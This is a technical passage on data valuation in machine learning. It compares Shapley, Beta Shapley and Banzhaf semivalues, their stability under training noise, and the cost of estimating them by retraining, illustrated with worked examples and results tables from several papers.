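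### Does an effect in a small coalition predict one in a large coalition?

Reducing noise helps only if the less noisy quantity is the one the user wants. Learning algorithms can behave oddly, or be undefined, on a handful of examples. Even where training works well, an example that is useful in a small training set may not be useful in a larger one.

The rates that Covert and colleagues measured differ between examples, so the ranking of examples can change with coalition size. Suppose one example contributes 10/s^1.5 on average to a coalition of size s, and another contributes 1/s. The first is about three times as valuable at s = 10, the two are equal at s = 100, and the second is about three times as valuable at s = 1,000.

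Covert and colleagues tested whether this matters by choosing 20 new examples from a pool of 1,000 and adding them to random training sets of two sizes. They chose the examples by their predicted contribution to a training set of either 100 or 1,000 examples. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for images (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB).

| How they chose the 20 examples | CIFAR-10, added to 100 | CIFAR-10, added to 1,000 | IMDB, added to 100 | IMDB, added to 1,000 |
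|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted contribution at 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| Predicted contribution at 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| At random | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best examples for a training set of 100 were little better than random ones for a set of 1,000. On a third data set, of particle-physics measurements, the two predictions did equally well at 1,000. Covert and colleagues did not test Beta Shapley, but with 1,000 examples the average coalition under Beta(16,1) contains only 59, so its ranking should resemble the one for small sets.

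They also found that, for logistic regression, contributions fell faster as data were added for examples far from the boundary between the two classes than for those near it. They suggest that any example helps to locate the boundary when data are scarce, but only nearby ones help to refine it later. Weighting small coalitions would then favour clear, typical examples over borderline ones.

This is less of a problem for finding label errors, because a wrong label usually does harm at any coalition size, and the harm is easier to detect in small coalitions. It is a more serious problem for pricing data or explaining a model trained on the full set, where the ranking of correctly labelled examples matters.

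### Numerical trouble with 1,000 examples

Wang and Jia left Beta Shapley out of their results on the four data sets with at least 1,000 examples, reporting that it was numerically unstable. The formula multiplies a very large number of coalitions by a very small weight per coalition. There are about 10²⁹⁹ coalitions of size 500 among 999 other examples, and about thirty more examples raise that number above 10³⁰⁸, roughly the largest that standard computer arithmetic can hold.

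The size weights themselves are ordinary numbers, and one can compute them without these extremes. Dividing the formula for p(s+1) by the one for p(s) gives

p(s+1) / p(s) = [(n−1−s) / (s+1)] · [(s+β) / (n−2−s+α)]

With β = 1, the first weight is p(0) = α/(n−1+α), and each later weight is the previous one multiplied by a ratio. For Beta(4,1) and three examples, this gives 4/6, then 4/6 × 2/5 = 4/15, then 4/15 × 1/4 = 1/15, as before. The weights can also be computed with logarithms. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pydvl*, the developers of pyDVL, a data valuation library, switched all semivalue coefficients to logarithms to avoid overflows. Together with Li and Yu's results on up to 2,000 examples, this suggests that the instability comes from the implementation rather than from Beta Shapley itself.

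### Choosing the parameters

Kwon and Zou give no rule for choosing α and β, and they expect the best weights to depend on the task and the data. They prove that drawing training examples in proportion to the size of their Beta Shapley values gives the most precise estimator possible as the data grow, when each example is valued by its effect on the fitted parameters rather than on the performance score. This theorem does not help choose the weights, because its formal version holds for every β of at least 1, which includes Beta(16,1), Data Shapley and Beta(1,4). In the limit, all of them, suitably rescaled, measure the effect of a tiny increase in an example's share of the data. Kwon and Zou leave open how quickly each one approaches the limit.

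A practical alternative is to try several sets of weights and keep the one that works best. This need not require more training, because the weights are applied only after the models have been scored. In the three-example game, the same eight utilities gave the values for every semivalue. *One Sample Fits All*, by Li and Yu (2024), extends the idea to data sets too large for exact calculation. For each example and each coalition size, the method stores the average utility of sampled coalitions that contain the example and the average utility of those that do not. These averages can then be used to calculate values under any size weights. For all Beta Shapley values with α and β of at least 1, the number of utility evaluations needed for a fixed accuracy grows in proportion to n log n. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that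 new weights also require no new training runs when tuning language models to human preferences, but that they change which axioms the values satisfy.

Choosing the best weights requires a test with a known answer. Someone looking for label errors can flip some labels and see which weights find them, and someone adding data can measure accuracy on held-out examples. Covert and colleagues' results suggest matching the coalition size to the size of the training set that the new data will join. No such test exists for whether a payment is fair. In the three-example game, Beta(1,4) gives A and C equal values, while Beta(4,1) gives A 2.8 times the value of C, so A's owner would prefer Beta(4,1) and C's owner would prefer Beta(1,4).

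## Data Banzhaf and randomness in training

So far u(S) has been a fixed number, but retraining a neural network on the same subset usually gives a different score. Wang and Jia measured how much this changes the values and proposed Data Banzhaf as the semivalue that noisy scores change least.

### Retraining with new random seeds

They took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 and mislabelled 10% of them. For each kind of value, they drew 50,000 subsets and trained a small network on each subset five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. This gave five sets of values from the same subsets, which could differ only because of randomness in training. They then compared the five rankings of 20 images, five of which were mislabelled.

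| Semivalue | Mean Spearman correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Data Shapley | 0.038 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.856 |

With both leave-one-out and Data Shapley, the rankings from different runs were almost unrelated. With each method, fewer than 10% of the images in the top half stayed there in all five runs, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Someone who used these values to discard the worst tenth of the images would discard mostly different images after retraining.

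### The Banzhaf value

Lionel Penrose introduced the Banzhaf value in 1946 as a measure of voting power, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964. It is the plain average of an example's marginal contributions to all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other examples:

φᵢ(u) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [u(S with i) − u(S)]

In the three-example game, A's marginal contributions are 0.6, 0, 0.5 and 0, so its value is 1.1/4 = 0.275. B has the same value. C's value is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.125. The total is 0.675, slightly less than the full set's 0.7, because Data Banzhaf does not satisfy efficiency.

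The same value is also the average utility of all subsets that contain i minus the average utility of those that do not. For A, these averages are 0.65 and 0.375, which again differ by 0.275. Wang and Jia also point out that the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the additive function that best fits u by least squares over all subsets.

For 2,000 images, about 95% of the weight falls on coalitions of roughly 955 to 1,045 images, so the Banzhaf value effectively measures what an image adds to a random half of the data.

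### How much of the stability comes from the estimator?

Training a model on every subset of 2,000 images is infeasible, so the seed experiment compared estimates, each based on 50,000 subsets. For Data Shapley, Wang and Jia added images one at a time in random order. Each order uses 2,000 subsets, so 50,000 subsets cover only 25 orders, and each image's value is an average of 25 marginal contributions. For Data Banzhaf, they used an estimator that reuses every trained model for every image. Each value is the difference between the average score of about 25,000 models trained with the image and the average score of about 25,000 trained without it.

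Suppose that each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The noise in an estimated Data Shapley value is then √(2/25)·σ, or about 0.28σ, compared with 0.009σ for Data Banzhaf. An exact Data Shapley value would have noise of only about 0.001σ. If accuracy varies by one percentage point between runs, the noise is 0.0028 for the estimate and 0.00001 for the exact value. The average Data Shapley value is at most 1/2,000, or 0.0005, so the estimate's noise is several times larger than the average, while the exact value's noise is much smaller. On these assumptions, the correlation of 0.038 is mostly due to how few orders the budget allowed, and is only weak evidence about the effect of Data Shapley's size weights.

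Wang and Jia acknowledge that their results depend on the estimators, and say they chose the best known one for each value. The comparison is therefore fair for someone with a fixed computing budget. Agreement between the five runs does not show that the estimates are accurate, because all the runs share the errors that come from the choice of subsets.

In a smaller test without estimators, Wang and Jia computed exact values for ten synthetic points and added Gaussian noise to the scores. As Li and Yu report, Data Banzhaf again had the most stable ranking, so its weights do account for some of the advantage.

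### The safety margin

To compare semivalues without reference to any estimator, Wang and Jia ask how much noise it takes to reverse the order of two examples. Any semivalue would fail this test for two examples that are almost equally good, so they consider only pairs with a clear difference. Examples i and j are τ-distinguishable if, at every size s from 0 to n − 2, the average of

u(S with i) − u(S with j)

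over coalitions S of size s that contain neither is at least τ. The gap τ refers to utilities without noise.

The safety margin is the length of the smallest change to the utility function that makes i and j tie or swap places, for the least favourable utility function that distinguishes them by τ. Length here means the square root of the sum of squared changes to all 2ⁿ scores. The published margins are:

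| Semivalue | Safety margin | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ |
| Data Shapley | τ(n−1) / √(Σ 1/(n−2 choose s)), with s from 0 to n−2 | 5.8τ |
| Data Banzhaf | τ·2^(n/2−1) | 16τ |

All three are too large by a factor of √2. Under leave-one-out, i ranks above j if the model does better without j than without i. Lowering the first score by τ/2 and raising the second by τ/2, a change of length τ/√2, is enough to produce a tie. The proof includes only one of the two scores. The same factor applies to every semivalue, so the comparison between them still holds.

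To see why equal weights win, write the difference between two values as

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ c(S)·[u(S with i) − u(S with j)]

where S runs over the coalitions that contain neither example. The weights c(S) always add up to one, so if the gap is exactly τ at every size, every semivalue gives φᵢ − φⱼ = τ. An adversary who wants to erase this difference with the smallest possible change will concentrate on the coalitions with the largest weights. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on a single coalition. For ten examples, Data Shapley gives 1/9 to the empty coalition and 1/630 to each coalition of four. Data Banzhaf gives all 256 coalitions the same weight, so there is no weak point to attack. Formally, the margin is largest when the sum of the squared weights is smallest, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this happens when they are all equal.

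Semivalues whose weights alternate between odd and even coalition sizes can match Data Banzhaf's margin, which is the largest of any semivalue. Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use such weights. With three training examples, Data Shapley has weights of this kind, so it ties with Data Banzhaf.

Data Banzhaf's margin grows exponentially with n, but so does the number of scores that can contain noise. Noise with a root-mean-square size of r per coalition has length r·2^(n/2). Setting this equal to the published margin gives r = τ/2 for every n. With the correction, the smallest damaging change alters the score of each coalition that contains exactly one of the two examples by τ/2 and leaves the other half of the scores unchanged. Data Banzhaf therefore tolerates an error in each score of about half the gap, however large the data set is.

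### Where the guarantee applies

Training noise is not chosen to affect the most heavily weighted coalitions. Wang and Jia list the worst-case assumption as a limitation but defend it by arguing that the actual noise is too hard to describe. Even for one-input regression trained by gradient descent from a random start, they find that the test error follows a distribution without a tractable formula. Scores may also be wrong for other reasons, such as software bugs or tampering.

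The result does not depend entirely on this assumption. The calculation above also shows that equal weights give the least noise relative to the gap when the noise is independent across coalitions and has the same variance in each. Equal weights are best for the same reason when averaging independent measurements of equal precision.

Requiring a gap at every coalition size is more restrictive, and A and C in the three-example game do not meet this requirement. A alone scores 0.4 more than C alone, but A with B scores 0.1 less than C with B, so no positive τ fits. A and B always contribute equally, so there is no gap between them, and B and C fail for the same reason as A and C. The theorem therefore covers no pair in this game.

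The requirement also fits poorly with the evidence that marginal contributions shrink as coalitions grow. Suppose one example adds 0.1/s to the accuracy of coalitions of size s, and another adds 0.05/s. At s = 1,000 the gap is 0.005 percentage points, and τ cannot exceed the smallest gap at any size. The guarantee then covers errors of at most about 0.0025 points per score, less than the 0.01 points that a single answer counts for on a test of 10,000 images. The ranking may still be stable in practice, but the theorem would not be the reason.

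In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how small such effects can be. They removed single images from a CIFAR-10 training set of 500, retrained a small network from ten random starts, and tested whether the loss on each test image had changed. A well-calibrated test gives an average p-value of 0.5 when there is no effect. The average was 0.69, and it was 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. They found some training images with a consistent effect on particular test images, but these pairs were rare.

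If the gap is larger in small coalitions, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument the best weights c(S) are proportional to the gap rather than equal, so each small coalition gets more weight than each large one. Kwon and Zou's case for emphasising small coalitions and Wang and Jia's case for equal weights thus rest on different assumptions about how the signal changes with coalition size.

### Reweighting data and finding label errors

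A stable ranking can still be a poor one, so Wang and Jia tested how useful the values are on 13 classification data sets, using neural networks and 100,000 sampled subsets for each kind of value. In the first task, they rescaled the values to between 0 and 1 and used them as training weights, so that the model learned mostly from high-valued examples. The table shows the resulting accuracy. For Beta Shapley, it shows the best of four parameter settings, chosen in hindsight.

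| Data set | Data Banzhaf | Data Shapley | Best Beta Shapley | Leave-one-out | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.745 | 0.740 | – | 0.708 | 0.733 |
| FMNIST | 0.591 | 0.581 | – | 0.584 | 0.586 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.642 | 0.635 | – | 0.618 | 0.609 |
| Click | 0.600 | 0.589 | – | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| Fraud | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| Creditcard | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.632 |
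| Vehicle | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.791 |
| Apsfail | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Phoneme | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.758 |
| Wind | 0.832 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.825 |
| Pol | 0.856 | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.841 |
| CPU | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.829 |

Data Banzhaf is best or tied for best on 11 of the 13 datasets, but its lead over Data Shapley is never more than 2.4 percentage points. On MNIST the lead is half a point, well within the standard error of almost three points.

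In the second task, they flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. Flagging at random would give an F1 score of about 0.1.

| Data set | Data Banzhaf | Data Shapley | Best Beta Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.193 | 0.135 | – | 0.165 |
| FMNIST | 0.156 | 0.135 | – | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.152 | – | 0.086 |
| Click | 0.206 | 0.116 | – | 0.096 |
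| Fraud | 0.470 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.157 |
| Creditcard | 0.270 | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.113 |
| Vehicle | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.123 |
| Apsfail | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.420 | 0.096 |
| Phoneme | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.236 | 0.115 |
| Wind | 0.360 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.073 |
| Pol | 0.470 | 0.440 | 0.400 | 0.097 |
| CPU | 0.350 | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.107 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.422 | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.153 |

Here Data Banzhaf is best on only six of the 13 data sets. Wang and Jia describe its overall performance as the best, but Data Shapley's mean score is slightly higher, 0.348 against 0.329. Data Shapley leads clearly on Fraud, Wind, CPU and 2DPlanes. All four are among the smaller data sets, where the same budget covers many more random orders. This again suggests that the estimator accounts for part of Data Shapley's weakness elsewhere.

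### Weighted Banzhaf values

Later in 2023, Li and Yu questioned whether one half is the right inclusion probability. A weighted Banzhaf value includes each of the other examples independently with a fixed probability t, so its size weights are

p(s) = (n−1 choose s) · tˢ(1−t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ

Data Banzhaf is the case t = 0.5. At t = 0, an example's value is the utility of that example alone. In the three-example game, A's value is 0.6 − 0.7t + 0.1t² and C's is 0.2 − 0.2t + 0.1t², so A ranks above C when t is less than 0.8 and below C when t is greater than 0.8.

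Instead of allowing any noise, Li and Yu assume a particular structure, which they call Kronecker noise. Each example has two random numbers with mean zero, one that applies when the example is absent from the training set and one that applies when it is present. The noise in u(S) is the product of the n numbers that apply to S. Let v₀ and v₁ be the variances of the "absent" and "present" numbers, and r their covariance. If r is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

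t = (v₀ − r) / (v₀ + v₁ − 2r)

When v₀ = v₁, every score is equally noisy and t is one half, which agrees with Wang and Jia's result. If v₀ = 1.5, v₁ = 0.5 and r = 0, each additional example cuts the noise variance to a third, and t rises to 0.75. The formula thus gives more weight to coalitions with more reliable scores.

Li and Yu use "most robust" in a different sense. They minimise the worst-case entropy of the values, a measure of how much the values vary from run to run. This criterion doesn't include how far apart the true values are, though a ranking depends on both the variation and these gaps.

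They checked the formula on sets of ten examples, small enough to compute exact values. With artificial Kronecker noise, it predicted the most stable semivalue well, and this was not always Data Banzhaf. With real training noise on two data sets, the fitted values of t were 0.526 and 0.534, which give almost the same semivalue as Data Banzhaf.

For larger sets of 1,000 or 2,000 examples, they tried 21 values of t from 0 to 1 instead of fitting the noise. They trained with ten random seeds and averaged the Spearman correlations over all 45 pairs of rankings. The table shows six of their 20 data sets. Its last column gives the t that worked best for finding flipped labels.

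| Data set | Most stable t | Correlation at that t | Data Banzhaf | Beta(16,1) | Data Shapley | Best t for label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.05 |
| bioresponse | 0.00 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.05 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.204 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.530 | 0.197 | 0.05 |
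| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.601 | 0.325 | 0.05 |

Data Banzhaf's correlation was at least 0.56 on all 20 data sets, while Data Shapley's never exceeded 0.33. This supports Wang and Jia's main finding, although the Data Shapley estimator again reused far less of the computation. But t = 0.5 was the most stable choice only on the letter data set, and the best for finding label errors only on MNIST.

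No t performed best in both tests on any of the 20 data sets. A value at t = 0 depends only on models trained on one example or none, so it may be easy to reproduce but reveal little about the example's use in a larger set. But wrong labels do the most visible damage in small coalitions, so a low t can find them even where the scores are noisy. Li and Yu offer no method for choosing the best t in advance on data sets of realistic size.

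The two groups' results also conflict on individual data sets. On the CPU data set, Wang and Jia found that Data Shapley detected label errors better than Data Banzhaf, with scores of 0.46 and 0.35. Li and Yu found the reverse, with 0.39 for Data Shapley and 0.65 for Data Banzhaf, but they used a different model, a larger training set and twice the share of wrong labels.

### Later tests

In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared 11 valuation methods on training sets of 1,000 examples. Data Banzhaf was no better than random at finding flipped labels, while Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were clearly better. They also removed the highest-valued examples first, which should lower accuracy quickly if the values are good. Accuracy fell faster under Data Banzhaf than under random removal, but it generally fell faster still under Data Shapley and Beta Shapley.

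This is weak evidence against the Banzhaf value itself. Jiang and colleagues trained only 1,000 models for Data Banzhaf, so each value was the difference between two averages of about 500 scores. For Data Shapley they used at least 300 random orders, each requiring up to 1,000 trainings, though they cut an order short once the score stopped changing. They also used logistic regression, which has little or none of the training noise that Data Banzhaf is meant to withstand.

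*Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) compares several ways of estimating Banzhaf values from noisy scores and shows that the choice of estimator matters. The simplest method, which samples separate marginal contributions for each example, did worst at every noise level, probably because each contribution is a difference between two noisy scores.

*SCARV* (2026), a study of rankings for text data, treats stability across seeds, agreement with a reference value, and usefulness for selecting data as separate goals. A ranking can correlate well with leave-one-out values and still change from seed to seed.

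All of these methods treat training randomness as an error to average away. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead study how the training data affect the whole distribution of results over repeated runs. Some training examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. If u(S) is the average score over many runs, no semivalue can detect a change that leaves the mean the same, however stable its ranking is.

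## The cost of estimating values by retraining

Almost every semivalue depends on the scores of a vast number of subsets, and each score requires training a model. In Wang and Jia's seed experiment, training 50,000 models covered only 25 random orders of 2,000 images.

### Why exact values need about 2ⁿ models

With the empty subset's utility set to zero, an exact calculation requires training and scoring a model on each of the other 2ⁿ − 1 subsets, which is seven trainings for the three-example game. At one second per training, 20 examples take 12 days and 30 take 34 years. Leave-one-out is the only one of the main semivalues that doesn't require training on every subset. To check their estimates against exact values, Li and Yu used 24 training examples, which have about 16.8 million subsets.

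An exact method must train on every non-empty subset unless it uses some knowledge of the utility function, because the Data Shapley formula gives the score of each one a nonzero weight. Two utility functions that differ on only one of these subsets give different values, and a method that never trains on that subset cannot distinguish them.

Shapley values can be hard to compute even with a complete formula for the utility. Jia and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Deng and Papadimitriou that computing the Shapley value can be #P-complete. Problems in the class #P ask how many solutions a puzzle has when each solution is easy to check, and a fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would also solve every problem in the class NP. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) adds that exact computation remains intractable for some games that a short set of rules describes completely.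 These results concern the worst case, and some learning algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, have enough structure for a fast exact formula.

### Permutation sampling

The standard estimate of Data Shapley uses the random orders of arrival described earlier, but samples some of them instead of listing them all. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set every example's estimated value to zero.
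2. Draw a random order of the n examples and start from the score of the empty subset.
3. Train a model on the first example in the order and score it.
4. Credit that example with the change in score.
5. Add the next example, train again from scratch, and credit it with the new change. Continue to the end of the order.
6. Average each example's credits over all the orders so far, then draw another order. Stop when the averages settle.

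If the order A, C, B comes up first in the three-example game, A receives 0.6, C receives 0.1 and B receives 0. The estimates are poor after one order, but they add up to 0.7, as the credits do in every order. They are also unbiased, meaning they are neither too high nor too low on average.

Processing one ordering of 1,000 examples takes up to 1,000 training runs, so 1,000 orderings take up to a million. At one second per run, that is 11.6 days on one machine. The orderings do not depend on one another, so 100 machines could finish in under three hours.

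The estimate of an example's value is more accurate when the example's contribution varies less between orders. In the three-example game, the standard deviation of the contribution is 0.285 for A and 0.047 for C. After 1,000 orders, the standard errors are about 0.009 for A and 0.0015 for C. Halving them would take four times as many orders.

### Truncated Monte Carlo

Ghorbani and Zou skip trainings near the end of each order, where one more example usually changes the score very little. They first train on the full set and choose a performance tolerance. Before each new training, their algorithm compares the current score with the full set's score. If the gap is smaller than the tolerance, the algorithm skips the remaining trainings in that order and gives the remaining examples zero credit.

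Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on how much a fixed model's score varies when they repeatedly redraw the test set from its own cases, a technique called the bootstrap. For a model that is right on 80% of 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the score is about 1.3 percentage points.

Truncation introduces a bias that sampling more orders does not remove. Suppose the tolerance in the three-example game is 0.15. Any order that starts with A or B reaches 0.6 after one example, which is within 0.15 of the full set's 0.7, so evaluation stops there. C therefore gets credit only in the two orders where it comes first.

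| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.7 |
| With truncation | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.067 | 0.633 |

The six orders now take nine trainings, including one on the full set, instead of 18. A and B keep their full values, but C loses half of its value because its contribution is small and does not shrink.

In each order, the skipped contributions sum to less than the tolerance in absolute value, so the total of the values is off by less than the tolerance. Individual values can be off by more. If one late example would raise accuracy by three points and the next would lower it by three, the skipped contributions sum to zero, and truncation counts each of them as zero. The tolerance is also large compared with a typical value. With 1,000 examples and a full-set accuracy of 80%, the average Data Shapley value is 0.08 points, about a sixteenth of the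 1.3-point tolerance above.

Ghorbani and Zou report that truncation greatly reduced computation in their experiments without significant bias. They justify the tolerance by saying that estimates need not be more precise than the noise in the score. However, the noise in a difference between two scores is smaller, because models that differ by one training example give the same answer on nearly all test cases, and a test set that happens to be easy raises both scores. Truncation in effect moves weight from large coalitions to small ones. This may do little harm when the values are used to find label errors, but it matters more when they are used to divide money.

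### What the error guarantees promise

To compare methods, let the combined error be the square root of the sum of the n squared errors. A method has an (ε, δ) guarantee if its combined error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Jia and colleagues give the number of orders that permutation sampling needs for this when all scores lie within a range r:

(2r²n/ε²) · log(2n/δ)

Each order requires n trainings, so the total grows roughly as n² log n. Some models can be updated with one new example without retraining from scratch. For these, a whole order takes about as much computation as one full training, which saves a factor of n.

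The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each contribution lies between −r and r, so it is very conservative. For 1,000 examples, scores between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, it takes 1,000 orders to guarantee that no value is off by more than 0.146, even though the average value is at most 0.001. Actual errors are usually far smaller, because most contributions are much smaller than 1.

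An estimate can have a small absolute error and still be useless. If 1,000 examples all have true values near 0.0008, assigning zero to every one gives a combined error of only about 0.025, with no training at all. Jia and colleagues prove a related result for stable learning algorithms, meaning those whose model changes little when one example is removed. When n is large, giving every example an equal share approximates the true values well, although it doesn't rank the examples. To guarantee anything about rankings, ε has to shrink as n grows, at least as fast as 1/√n in the example above, which multiplies the number of trainings by a further factor of n.

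### Group testing

In permutation sampling, each score contributes to the estimates of at most two examples, the one just added and the one added next. Jia and colleagues looked for a method in which every score helps to value every example. They borrowed the idea from group testing, which finds defective items by testing pooled samples.

Their method draws a subset size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n−k), draws a random subset of that size, and trains a model on it. After T trainings, it estimates the difference between the values of examples i and j as

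(Z/T) · [sum of scores of subsets with i but not j − sum of scores of subsets with j but not i]

where Z = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)). It then looks for values that match these differences and add up to the utility of the full set.

For three examples, Z is 3 and the six subsets of one or two examples are equally likely. If each subset is drawn once, the estimated difference in value between A and C is (3/6) · (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.7) = 0.15, where the four scores are for A, A with B, C, and B with C. The same calculation gives a difference of zero between A and B. Since the three values sum to 0.7, C's value is 0.133 and A's and B's are each 0.283, which are the exact Data Shapley values.

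Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, tightened the analysis to show that the method uses on the order of (n/ε²) · log n · log(n/δ) trainings, almost a factor of n fewer than permutation sampling. They also simplified the method by adding an imaginary example that never changes the score. Its value is zero, so the difference in value between a real example and the imaginary one is the real example's value.

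The practical advantage of group testing is much less clear. Jia and colleagues reported that it ran several orders of magnitude faster on large sets of images. But Wang and Jia write in their note that several later studies, including their own test of the improved version, found no visible advantage over permutation sampling.

Part of the reason is that a subset helps estimate the difference between i and j only if it contains exactly one of them. With 1,000 examples, only about 13% of subsets do. The method also uses whole scores, which are much larger than the differences between them. If all scores are near 0.8, the estimated difference between two values has a standard error of about 0.0044 after a million trainings. The same million trainings give 1,000 random orders, which yield a smaller standard error as long as single contributions have a standard deviation below about 0.1. This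 is likely with 1,000 examples, since most coalitions contain hundreds of them.

Jia and colleagues also proposed a method for the case where a few examples hold most of the value. It uses compressed sensing, which recovers signals with only a few large entries from a small number of measurements, to reduce the number of training runs to order n log log n. The theorem assumes that adding data never lowers performance, so it does not cover datasets with harmful labels. The method also works best when the values are concentrated, but in their test on 1,000 handwritten digits, the 633 lowest-valued images still held about half of the total value.

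### Stratified sampling

A random order mixes contributions to coalitions of all sizes. Stratified sampling estimates the mean contribution mᵢ(s) separately at each size s, then combines the means using the size weights. This removes the variation caused by chance differences in coalition size.

The effect is large for A in the three-example game, because coalitions of one are the only size within which A's contribution varies. For the same number of sampled contributions, sampling all three sizes equally cuts the variance of A's estimate to about a quarter of what permutation sampling gives. Measuring the two constant contributions once each and using all the other samples for coalitions of one cuts it to about a twelfth.

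*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proves that stratified sampling, with the best allocation of samples, never has greater variance than permutation sampling. But sampling a contribution on its own takes two trainings, one with the example and one without, while sampling it as part of a random order takes only one. Stratification therefore has to cut the variance by more than half to save computation.

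The best allocation depends on how contributions vary at each size, which nobody knows in advance. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, allocated samples by assuming a range for the utility. According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), they assumed that a coalition's utility lies between two fixed multiples of its size, so contributions can vary more as coalitions grow. Under this assumption, the best allocation gives coalitions of size s a number of samples proportional to (s+1)^(2/3). With 1,000 examples, the largest coalition would get 100 times as many samples as the empty one.

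In machine learning the opposite is usually true, and contributions are largest and most variable in small coalitions. The survey describes an alternative, which is to take a few samples at every coalition size first and then divide the remaining budget according to the variance observed at each size.

If only the range r is known, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same order of trainings, (n²/ε²) · log(n/δ), for permutation sampling and for stratified sampling with equal numbers of samples at each size. Maleki and colleagues' error bound for stratified sampling is tighter than the one for simple random sampling only with more than (n+1)²/4 samples, or about 250,000 for 1,000 examples.

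### Maximum sample reuse for Data Banzhaf

Wang and Jia's seed experiment used a Data Banzhaf estimator that they call maximum sample reuse, because every subset's score counts towards every example's value. The estimator includes each example in a subset with probability one half. It estimates an example's value as the average score of the subsets that contain it minus the average score of the subsets that don't.

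They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any of the n values is at most ε after a number of trainings of order

log(n/δ) / ε²

Estimating each example's value from separate samples would take n times as many samples. With δ = 0.05, going from 1,000 to a million examples raises ln(n/δ) only from 9.9 to 16.8. But each training run takes longer on a larger set, and a fixed ε becomes less useful because the values shrink as the set grows.

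Wang and Jia also prove that any method that keeps the largest error below ε, with a fixed probability above one half, needs at least on the order of 1/ε trainings. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound for their own estimator is larger by a factor of 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 0.01. A much better method might therefore exist, although they describe theirs as close to optimal.

No similar difference of averages gives the Data Shapley value. Wang and Jia prove this in general, and the three-example game shows why. Suppose some way of drawing random subsets did give that value. Let a be the chance that the subset contains A, and b the chance that it leaves out B.

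- The subset containing only A counts towards A's first average and B's second. For Data Shapley, its score needs weight 1/3 in A's value, where A joins no one, and weight 1/6 in B's value, where B joins one other example. The chance of drawing it must therefore equal both a/3 and b/6, so b is twice a.
- The subset containing A and C needs weight 1/6 in A's value and 1/3 in B's. The chance of drawing it must equal both a/6 and b/3, so a is twice b.

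Both can hold only if a and b are zero. For Data Banzhaf, all these weights are 1/4, so both subsets require only that a equals b. The same argument allows weighted Banzhaf values, where each additional member multiplies a coalition's weight by a constant factor. Li and Yu's estimator for them works this way.

One could still estimate Data Shapley by drawing subsets as for Data Banzhaf and multiplying their scores by correction factors. But with 24 examples, the factor for the smallest subsets is in the hundreds of thousands, so a few rare subsets would dominate the estimate.

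### One set of trainings for all semivalues

Grouping the scores by subset size avoids these factors. The mean contribution mᵢ(s) equals the average score of subsets of size s + 1 that contain i, minus the average score of subsets of size s that do not contain i. For A and coalitions of one, this is (0.6 + 0.7)/2 − (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25, as before. Each score updates one average for every example.

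*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) uses such averages to estimate the Shapley value, in a method called Stratified SVARM. If the variance of the scores at each size stays bounded, the mean squared error of a single estimated value after T trainings is of order log n / (T − n log n).

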